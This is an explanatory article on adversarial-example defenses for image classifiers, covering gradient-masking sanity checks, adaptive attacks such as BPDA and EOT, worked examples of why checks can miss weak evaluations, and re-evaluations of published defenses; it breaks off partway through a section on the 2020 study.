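# Why adversarial defenses that pass gradient masking checks still fall to adaptive attacks

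## What do the sanity checks for gradient masking test, and what is an adaptive attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Changing every pixel by a few percent, too little for a person to notice, can often make such a network label a dog as a truck.

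Researchers test a defense mainly by attacking it. A failed attack may mean that the defense works and no adversarial example lies within the attacker's reach. It could also mean that many do, but the attack missed them because the defense spoiled the gradients that guide the search, which is called gradient masking. Researchers look for gradient masking with generic sanity checks, which test whether an attack behaves as a sound attack must. They also build adaptive attacks, each designed for a specific defense.

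### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which sets limits on the attacker's goal and knowledge and on how far the attacker may change an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, since without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels.

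A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defense. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which may include probabilities or only the winning label. Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the attacker knows the method. A defense may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, in which case the white-box attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

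What one would like to measure is the worst the attacker can do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The worst-case loss of a model *f* is the average, over inputs *x* with true label *y*, of the largest loss *L* (degree of error) it has on any permitted variant *x′* of *x*. The largest loss is usually intractable to compute for all but small networks, so evaluators use whatever *x′* their attack finds instead. They publish robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound on true robustness, and a weak attack makes it too high.

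### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search for *x′* is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses. In the ℓ∞ case each step is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big)$$

*B* is the set of all inputs within ε of the original, and the search starts at a random point in it. The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, because under an ℓ∞ limit the steepest increase in loss comes from moving every pixel by the same amount, the step size α. Proj then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. An evaluator repeats this tens, hundreds or thousands of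 times. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it works by increasing the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker related attack, takes a single large step. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but looks for the smallest change that succeeds. All of these methods rely only on the gradient to choose how to change the input.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

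*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. The output jumps from one label to another with no slope in between, so a gradient attack has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples computed on a smooth imitation of the classifier often still fool the original.

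The paper also measured the effect on neural networks. The attacker trained a substitute model on the target's answers to queries, computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and sent them to the target. The target had gone through adversarial training, in which the defender adds adversarial examples to the training data. These examples changed the inputs by up to 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, examples computed from the target's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, and examples computed on the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The substitute attack used less information about the target but succeeded almost four times as often, which makes sense only if the target's gradients were misleading. When the defender trained with changes of up to 0.3 instead, the two rates at that budget fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, which closed most of the gap.

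In that experiment the masking was a by-product of training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable. It calls this masking obfuscated gradients and identifies three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some component is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defense that rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.68 leaves the encoding unchanged, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Numerical instability can also shatter the gradients of a component that is mathematically differentiable.

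Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defense enlarges the image to a random size and randomly pads it with zeros before classifying it. An attacker who computes a single gradient gets the gradient for only one combination of size and padding, and the defense randomizes both again the next time it runs.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next evaluation. The loop acts as one extremely deep network, and a gradient passing back through it tends to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. PixelDefend does this when it uses a generative model to move a suspect image toward a more probable one before classification.

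### BPDA and EOT

Gradient masking makes the gradient useless but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. An attacker therefore needs only a rough substitute for the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues provided one for each form of masking.

For shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A neural network computes a gradient in two passes: forward, from input to output, and then backward, multiplying derivatives layer by layer until it reaches the input. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass only, it replaces the component that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. The simplest case is a defense that cleans an image with a preprocessor *g* before handing it to a classifier *f*. Cleaning barely alters the image, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and the identity function can stand in for *g*:

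$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Restricting the smooth function to the backward pass matters a good deal. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times weaker, presumably because the attack was then optimizing against a different model from the deployed one.

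For randomness the remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed for a different purpose. They wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, and they optimized an object's surface pattern over many random poses, distances and lighting conditions at once. In 100 photographs of their 3D-printed turtle, the classifier saw a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. Against a defense with internal randomness *r* the attacker can average too, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The single gradient in the PGD step gives way to

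$$\bar{g} = \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x;r_1),y)+\dots+\nabla_x L(f(x;r_n),y)}{n}$$

At each step of EOT, the attacker draws the randomness *n* times (*r*₁ to *r*ₙ), averages the *n* gradients, and moves in the average direction. The draws have to be fresh at every step. The paper that proposed the random-resizing defense reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

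When a loop in the defense makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop or can reparameterize the input. To reparameterize, the attacker writes the input as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is differentiable and the loop leaves *h*(*z*) unchanged, and then searches over *z*.

### The sanity checks

An evaluator first has to suspect gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviors that tend to indicate it, and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues expanded these into a longer checklist. An evaluator can run the checks without a theory of why the defense works.

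- Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks. PGD can take a first step as good as the fast gradient sign method's and then go on improving it. If the single step does better, the iterative search has probably got stuck at a local optimum, or somebody has set it up wrongly.
- A larger budget should never help the defender. Every change that the attacker may make at ε = 0.01 is still allowed at ε = 0.02, so the success rate can stay level or rise, but it cannot fall. Athalye and colleagues expect more than that: a much larger budget should bring a much higher success rate.
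- At large budgets, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn every picture into the same solid gray, and no classifier can tell identical pictures apart. Trouble should start well before that on CIFAR-10, where noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognizable. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, people can often still read the digit at 0.3.
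- Unbounded attacks should reach 100% success. An attacker with no budget at all can swap the image for a real picture of something else. If the attack still fails on some inputs, the fault is in the attack.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random search. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and has the gradients besides. Examples transferred from a substitute model, or 100,000 random points inside the budget, should not succeed where gradient descent has failed. Carlini and colleagues want this compared input by input, since averages can conceal the exceptions.
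- Doubling the number of iterations should change nothing. If the success rate is still climbing, the search stopped too early. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues know of cases that needed a million. Hardly any realistic threat model would allow an attacker 100 steps and forbid 1,000.

The sanity checks for gradient masking test the attack used to evaluate a defense. Several compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can, and check that the stronger one did at least as well. The checks at large and unlimited budgets compare the measured result with one known in advance. A failed check shows that a better attack exists than the one the evaluator ran, so the reported robust accuracy is too high. Passing the checks does not prove that the reported accuracy is right, and Carlini and colleagues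 write that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

A warning sign also helps only if researchers act on it. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, with adversarial training added, against its own iterative white-box attack. It also reported that a black-box attack, using examples transferred from another model, cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a black-box one, so this result was enough to put the 80% in doubt. Athalye and colleagues later used BPDA to reduce the defense's accuracy to 30%, less than the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

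### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. Because the attack must come after the defense is final, designers who change the defense after an evaluation need a new adaptive attack.

Running well-known attacks at their default settings does not count as an adaptive attack, however strong those attacks are. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned them against earlier defenses, so there is a good chance they will do badly against a new one. BPDA and EOT are tools for building adaptive attacks, but a given use of them is adaptive only if someone has worked out which component of the defense blocks the gradient and what could replace it.

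Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, gave an early and thorough demonstration by attacking ten detectors from seven recent papers. Detectors are components that reject inputs they classify as adversarial. Carlini and Wagner tested each one against attackers with up to three levels of knowledge: unaware of the detector, aware of its type but not its parameters, and fully informed. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had.

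The informed attacks show what adapting involves. One detector was a second neural network that outputs a score *Z_D*, positive when it judges the input adversarial. It caught 98% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the detector and the *N*-class classifier into a single classifier with *N* + 1 classes, the last one meaning "adversarial", with the score

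$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where *Z_F* holds the original classifier's raw class scores, or logits. The extra class wins exactly when the detector fires. An ordinary targeted attack on *G* therefore has to fool the classifier and get past the detector together, and it succeeded every time. The average change it needed on MNIST was 2.31 in ℓ2 norm, against 2.05 without any defense.

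The merged attack failed on another detector, which ran the network 30 times with random neurons switched off (dropout) and rejected any input on which the runs disagreed. The detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples, and an evaluation that stopped there would have overstated its robustness. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scale of the function they were optimizing. They dropped the merged classifier and attacked the summed loss of several networks, each with its random choices fixed, which raised the success rate to 98%. This detector was the most resistant of the ten, and on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, though still invisible. Five of the other detectors added no robustness against an informed attacker.

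### From re-evaluations to guidelines

The next large re-evaluation of published defenses was the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. They examined the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and were accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model stated in its own paper. The last column gives each defense's accuracy under their attacks, without any adversarial training its designers had combined it with.

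| Defense | How it works | Form of masking | What got past it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | Shattered, partly random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighboring data | Shattered | High-confidence examples made on the undefended model | 5% |
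| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | Gradients averaged over 10 draws | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Alters image size and position at random | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest output of a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |

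Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defenses in the table, had been tested by its designers only with single-step attacks. They had no iterative results to compare with, so they could not have used the first check on the list to detect masking. The two defenses outside the table were both variants of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. They noted that the stronger one, with 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, came from a paper that had run all five of their tests for masking.

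The guidelines followed in February 2019. Nine researchers, including Carlini, Athalye and several people who had built defenses, wrote them in response to a long run of broken defenses. Their introduction cites more than a dozen studies that had overturned published claims. They included each item on the checklist because they knew of several flawed defense evaluations that it would have exposed. They also called for more re-evaluations, having counted only one such paper for every ten that proposed a defense.

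*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and called such attacks the de facto standard. The paper also broke thirteen more defenses, almost all of which had been through some kind of adaptive evaluation. Later work has continued this practice. For example, *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proposed a test-time defense and included an adaptive evaluation that used EOT.

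## Why can a vulnerable defense pass the checks?

A model is robust at an input if no change within the budget makes it give a wrong label, so a claim of robustness covers a very large set of images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 brightness levels lets the attacker set each of them to as many as 17 values. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps visits about 1,000 of the resulting images. Finding one that fools the model refutes the claim, but if the attack finds none, nearly the whole set remains untested. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack succeeds.

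### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the resulting error a name, obscurity:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(f,A)=R(f)-\hat{R}(f,A)$$

*R* is the share of inputs that some permitted change can flip to a wrong label, and *R̂* is the share that a particular attack *A* does flip. An attack can only find adversarial examples that exist, so *R̂* is never larger than *R*. Measured robust accuracy is 1 − *R̂*, so it can be too high but never too low.

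A weak attack always overestimates a defense's robustness, and testing on more images doesn't fix this. By contrast, ordinary accuracy measured on a random sample of test images may be too high or too low, and the error shrinks as the sample grows.

A weak attack can greatly overestimate a defense's robustness. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoising network that cleans each image before classification and had won a competition for adversarial defenses. On ImageNet photographs, the defended model kept 75% accuracy against adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, but PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced it to 0%. Gradient attacks on the full model can also overestimate robustness. For one adversarially trained MNIST model, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) found that robust accuracy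 was over 22 percentage points higher under PGD than under a gradient-free attack.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would have found adversarial examples if the model had any. If the evaluation fails a sanity check, it would not have. Passing a check rules out one known reason for the attack to fail, but the attack could still fail for unknown reasons. Carlini and colleagues expected the common flaws to become ones that their checklist was not based on. That seems likely, because designers who run the checks will fix the problems they find before publishing.

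### Two places where an attack can go wrong

An attack needs an objective and a method of maximizing it. The attacker wants the model to output a wrong label, but a label is either right or wrong, so it gives no gradient to follow. The attacker therefore maximizes a substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right label.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the error in a robustness estimate to three sources. One is the threat model, since a norm limit leaves out many changes that a person would not notice. The other two are the substitute loss that the attack maximizes and the method it uses to maximize it.

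Gradient masking is an extreme failure of the method, and most of the sanity checks look for symptoms of it.

The other failure is in the loss that the attack maximizes. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when even an optimizer guaranteed to find its maximum might return an input that the model still classifies correctly. With a consistent loss, a higher value always means a more successful attack. They list inconsistent losses as a problem for five of the thirteen defenses they broke.

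Even cross-entropy can be inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes three scores:

$$z_0=0.2a+0.8b,\qquad z_1=0.9a+0.4b,\qquad z_2=0.3a+0.9b$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. Take the input (−0.5, 0.2), whose correct label is 0, and let the attacker change each number by at most 0.2. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 1.02 at (−0.3, 0), where class 0 still has the highest score. At (−0.3, 0.4), class 2 has the highest score, but the cross-entropy is only 0.99. Cross-entropy rises when both other classes gain on the correct one, whereas the attack succeeds if just one overtakes it. A perfect optimizer would return (−0.3, 0), and the evaluator would count the input as robust.

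Xia and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Some failed PGD attacks raised the cross-entropy at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the model spread its probability over several classes, but the correct class still had the highest probability.

The margin loss avoids this inconsistency. It equals the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found it the most reliable loss on average but weaker than cross-entropy on some models, and concluded that no single loss is reliable enough alone.

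### A worked example

Suppose an input has two coordinates, *u* and *v*, and starts at (0, 0). The model's label flips when *u* reaches 3. The budget is an ℓ2 ball of radius 4, so the point (3, 0) is an adversarial example well inside it. The attacker, however, maximizes

$$L = u + 1.732\,v$$

The *v* term has no effect on the label. An attacker might include such a term after misjudging which parts of a defense matter.

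The gradient of *L* is (1, 1.732) everywhere, so the attack moves in a straight line and gains 0.5 in *u* for each unit of distance. It stops at the edge of the budget, at (2, 3.46), where *L* is 8. The label has not flipped, so the attacker concludes that the model is robust at this input. The attack has found the true maximum of *L* in the ball, but that point is not adversarial. The ball does contain adversarial points, but the highest value of *L* among them is 7.58, at (3, 2.65). The attack first succeeds at radius 6, although moving along *u* alone succeeds at radius 3.

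Now run the sanity checks on it.

- **Gradient quality and number of steps.** The gradient exists everywhere, is exact and contains no randomness. A single full-length step ends at the same point as PGD, so the single-step attack does no better. Doubling the number of steps changes nothing. The loss has only one peak in the ball, so restarting the climb from other points leads back to it.
- **Larger budgets.** Imagine a test set whose inputs lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 10 from the flip. At radius 4 the true robust accuracy is 60%, but the attack flips only inputs within distance 2 and gives 80%. As the radius grows, the measured accuracy falls steadily, reaching zero at radius 20 instead of 10. The curve has the expected shape, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true curve can't tell that this one is stretched to twice its width. An unbounded attack succeeds every time.
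- **Black-box attacks on the same loss.** A score-based black-box attack estimates the slope of a loss from the model's outputs. If it also maximizes *L*, it also ends at (2, 3.46). The comparison can't reveal a fault that both attacks share.
- **Random search.** In two dimensions about 7% of the ball lies beyond *u* = 3, so a hundred random points would almost certainly include an adversarial one. Add coordinates that affect neither the label nor *L*, until the input is as large as a CIFAR-10 image. A random point at distance 4 then typically has moved only about 0.07 along *u*. The adversarial share of the ball drops below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, and 100,000 samples will find nothing.

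A label-only attack would expose the vulnerability because it uses only the model's predicted label, so a badly chosen loss *L* can't affect it. The Boundary Attack, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, moves along the model's decision boundary and tries to get closer to the original input, accepting a step only if the label stays wrong. In the example, the nearest point on that boundary is (3, 0), at distance 3.

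The evaluator has to run such an attack to convergence. If it stops while still at distance 5, the model appears robust at radius 4. Carlini and colleagues write that the Boundary Attack often reaches distances comparable to those of the best white-box attacks but needs many more queries, and that black-box attacks needing over 100,000 queries are not unusual. Their checklist includes running at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, but lists this under common pitfalls rather than severe flaws.

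### Why randomness weakens the black-box comparison

Label-only attacks do poorly against defenses that draw fresh random numbers for each query. Suppose the model in the example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to *u* before choosing a label. At *u* = 2 it still gives the right label about 98% of the time. In the other 2% of queries, the attack gets a wrong label, accepts the step, and continues from a point that hardly ever fools the model. Nearly every further step then looks like a failure, so the attack stalls. The attacker could query each point many times and take the majority label, but that multiplies a query count that is already large. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomized models were the most common kind of model to defeat gradient-free attacks in general.

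*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that relied on gradient masking but showed none of the five behaviors listed by Athalye and colleagues. The defense, parametric noise injection (PNI), adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is much less useful for a randomized defense because the noise can weaken both.

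Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at a budget of 4/255. Under 10-step PGD, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy, and the network with noise in its weights kept 60.6%. Under EOT with 25 draws per step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had made the model slightly less robust and the standard attack much weaker. All five PNI variants they tested in this setting fell below the network without noise under EOT.

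Popovic and colleagues rely on PNI's designers for the claim that it passes all five checks. Their own results confirm only that PGD did better than the single-step attack. Still, the case shows that the checks can miss gradient masking if it is mild enough that PGD keeps making progress. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that had used the five checks to decide whether a defense relied on masking. They recommend adding EOT to the test, but warn that even this may not cover every case.

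### Climbing to the wrong peak

An attack can also fail when the loss is consistent and the gradient is accurate. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes a linear classifier with one input and three classes. Increasing the input narrows the gap between class 1 and the correct class, but class 1 never overtakes it within the budget. Decreasing the input lets class 2 overtake the correct class. The margin loss therefore rises in both directions, and PGD follows whichever slope it starts on. Half of all random starts lead to the edge of the budget where the model is still correct, so two starts find the adversarial example 75% of the time.

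They repeated the experiment with a million random three-class linear classifiers. PGD with two random starts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate dropped to 92.39% when the allowed perturbation could reach only one wrong class, which is more typical of good classifiers. They fix this by attacking each wrong class separately. In a linear model, the score difference between two classes has a constant slope, so this method always finds an adversarial example if one exists.

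Deep networks can have the same problem. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the margin loss into two parts, one that raises a wrong logit and one that lowers the right logit. When their gradients point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even if the smaller one leads to an adversarial example. Ma and colleagues ran all five checks on four published CIFAR-10 defenses with this imbalance and found no clear sign of obfuscated gradients in any.

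One of the four was adversarial interpolation training, a variant of adversarial training. These are the success rates they measured against it:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single-step | 23.1% |
| PGD | 27.5% |
| Examples transferred from an undefended model | 10.9% |
| SPSA, a gradient-free attack that uses the model's scores | 24.8% |
| 100,000 random points for each image on which PGD had failed | 0% |
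| PGD with no effective budget | 100% |

Every number is in the expected order. Ma and colleagues then built a PGD attack that maximizes one part of the margin loss for 20 steps and then the whole loss for 80. It reduced the defense's accuracy from 73.1% under ordinary PGD to 45.1%, and the accuracy of the other three defenses by 21 to 27 points. In a separate test, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation training only from 72.5% to 70.7%, so more computation alone would not have revealed the problem. When SPSA used the new sequence of losses, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. It had agreed with PGD earlier because both used the same loss, as in the worked example.

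Ma and colleagues suspected that one cause was label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. When they trained an ordinary, undefended network with it, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.9%. Accuracy under their two-stage attack was still 0%, so the robustness was only apparent.

They describe imbalanced gradients as a new type of gradient masking. The previous section defined masking as making gradients useless to an attacker, and by that definition this case lies between masking and an inconsistent loss. The gradient is usable and the loss is highest at an adversarial example, but gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum.

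### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Researchers often say that passing sanity checks is necessary but not sufficient, but whether that is right depends on what the checks are supposed to be necessary for. A perfect attack would find an adversarial example whenever the budget contains one. Some results are impossible for such an attack, while others would only be surprising.

| Check | What a perfect attack must do | What is only usual |
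|---|---|---|
| Iterative against single-step | Succeed wherever the single step does | Succeed on more inputs |
| Larger budget | Never succeed less often | Succeed more often at every increase |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 | Push accuracy to chance or below on balanced classes | Reach chance well before 0.5 |
| No budget | Succeed on every input, unless the model gives all inputs one label | – |
| White-box against black-box and random search | Succeed on every input where the others do | Succeed on more inputs |
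| Twice as many steps | Gain nothing | Settle within 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |

Apart from the two checks at extreme budgets, the middle column follows from the fact that no other attack with the same or a smaller budget can succeed where a perfect attack fails. An evaluation that violates this must have overestimated robust accuracy. The right column is based on experience. In the worked example, the single-step attack and PGD tie even though nothing is wrong with the search.

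The conditions in the middle column must hold for the measured accuracy to be exact. A good defense can still violate them, because a badly tuned attack on a truly robust model can fail several checks. Careful evaluations also violate them slightly. Uesato and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on which PGD left 47% accuracy. SPSA was weaker overall, leaving 51%, but it succeeded on 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Strictly, PGD failed the white-box check on those images, so 47% was too high by a fraction of a point.

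The 2019 checklist is much broader than this table, which explains why Carlini and colleagues call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. They write that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every recommendation. They also note that the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which they call one of the strongest known defenses, does not check off every item. Athalye and colleagues had earlier found that this work included all five of their tests for masking, but the 2019 list also includes rotating images, releasing a one-line script, removing components one at a time and considering data other than images. Some of these items apply only to certain defenses, so an unchecked item may mean only that nobody ran the test or that it didn't apply.

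Carlini and colleagues use the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" for a different claim, that a defense must withstand attacks that were not designed for it, but withstanding them shows little. Withstanding them is necessary in that case because a robust model resists every attack within its threat model, including the standard ones.

Their checklist also lists, as a severe flaw, failing to change the loss function as needed to cause misclassification. Unlike the sanity checks, this item is an instruction, so an evaluator can follow it badly without any measurement looking wrong. Two later papers, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), therefore propose tests of the attack itself.

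## Had the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 shown warning signs?

The worked example in the previous section proves that a vulnerable model can pass the checks, but not how often published defenses do. The best evidence on that is a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses. For each defense, they recorded what had struck them in the original paper before they attacked it. Most of the original papers contained a warning sign, and some of the signs were obvious.

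### How the study chose and attacked the defenses

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry chose defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, all leading machine learning conferences, so independent reviewers had thought each paper sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they did not get thirteen breaks out of thirteen by leaving out defenses that survived. Because the sample was not random, it cannot be used to estimate precisely what share of all published defenses would fall.

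For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code, wrote down hypotheses about why the evaluation might have missed something, built a loss, chose a way to maximize it, and repeated this as attacks failed. They kept to the threat model in each paper. All thirteen teams had released their code or supplied it on request, which saves re-evaluators a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention that in the 2018 re-evaluation of ICLR defenses, re-implementing the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

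Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers before publication. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

| Defense | Idea | Claimed | After re-evaluation | Budget | Warning sign in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many binary classifiers together spell out a code word for the class | 57% accuracy | Under 5% | ℓ∞, 0.031 | Nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5; no adaptive test |
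| Generative classifiers | Picks the class whose generative model best explains the image; rejects unusual scores | Standard attacks ineffective | 1% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Accuracy above 0% at budgets of 0.5 (MNIST) and 25/255 (CIFAR-10) |
| Temporal Dependency | Rejects speech if half the recording gives a different transcript | Low attack success | 100% attack success; median change 46, against 41 with no defense | ℓ∞, unbounded, on a 16-bit scale | An unbounded attack often failed |
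| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Compresses the image before classifying it | Over 75% (MNIST) | Median change of 14.8 pixels, against 15 with no defense | ℓ0, 55 pixels | Claim at a budget that can change what people see; no adaptive test |
| Mixup Inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adaptive attack little better than one ignorant of the defense |
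| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their predictions | 48.4% | 0% | ℓ∞, 0.01 | Only 10 attack steps; attacks in an odd order |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that noise easily changes or that lie far from any other class | 8.5% or 32% attack success at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0% accuracy, no attacks detected | As in the original paper | Two losses that should nearly agree did not |
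| ME-Net | Drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Custom attacks weaker than PGD with BPDA |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% with adversarial training | 0.16% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Masks gradients on purpose |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Trains each class toward a fixed target vector | 24% | Under 0.5% | ℓ∞, 0.031 | No failed check; no adaptive test |
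| EMPIR | Majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | ℓ∞, as given | No failed check; no adaptive test |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose logits shift too much under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | ℓ∞, 8/255 | None |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | None |

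The figures are for CIFAR-10 unless the table gives another dataset. Temporal Dependency is a defense for speech recognition. The two EMPIR figures use different perturbation budgets, but accuracy at the larger budget of 0.1 cannot be above the 1.5% found at 0.031.

Ten of the thirteen defenses ended up with little or no more robustness than an undefended model. The other three, Mixup Inference, ME-Net and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, kept some robustness. Mixup Inference scored 43.9%, but most of that came from the adversarially trained network it was applied to, which scored 42.5% alone. Combining either of the other two with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone.

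### Results that could not be right

Verma and Swami's paper on error-correcting codes had the clearest warning sign. Their defense gives each class a code word of zeros and ones and trains one binary classifier for each position. It predicts the class whose code word is closest to the classifiers' outputs. Because each classifier learns a different task, Verma and Swami hoped that no single small change to the input would fool enough of them to change the prediction.

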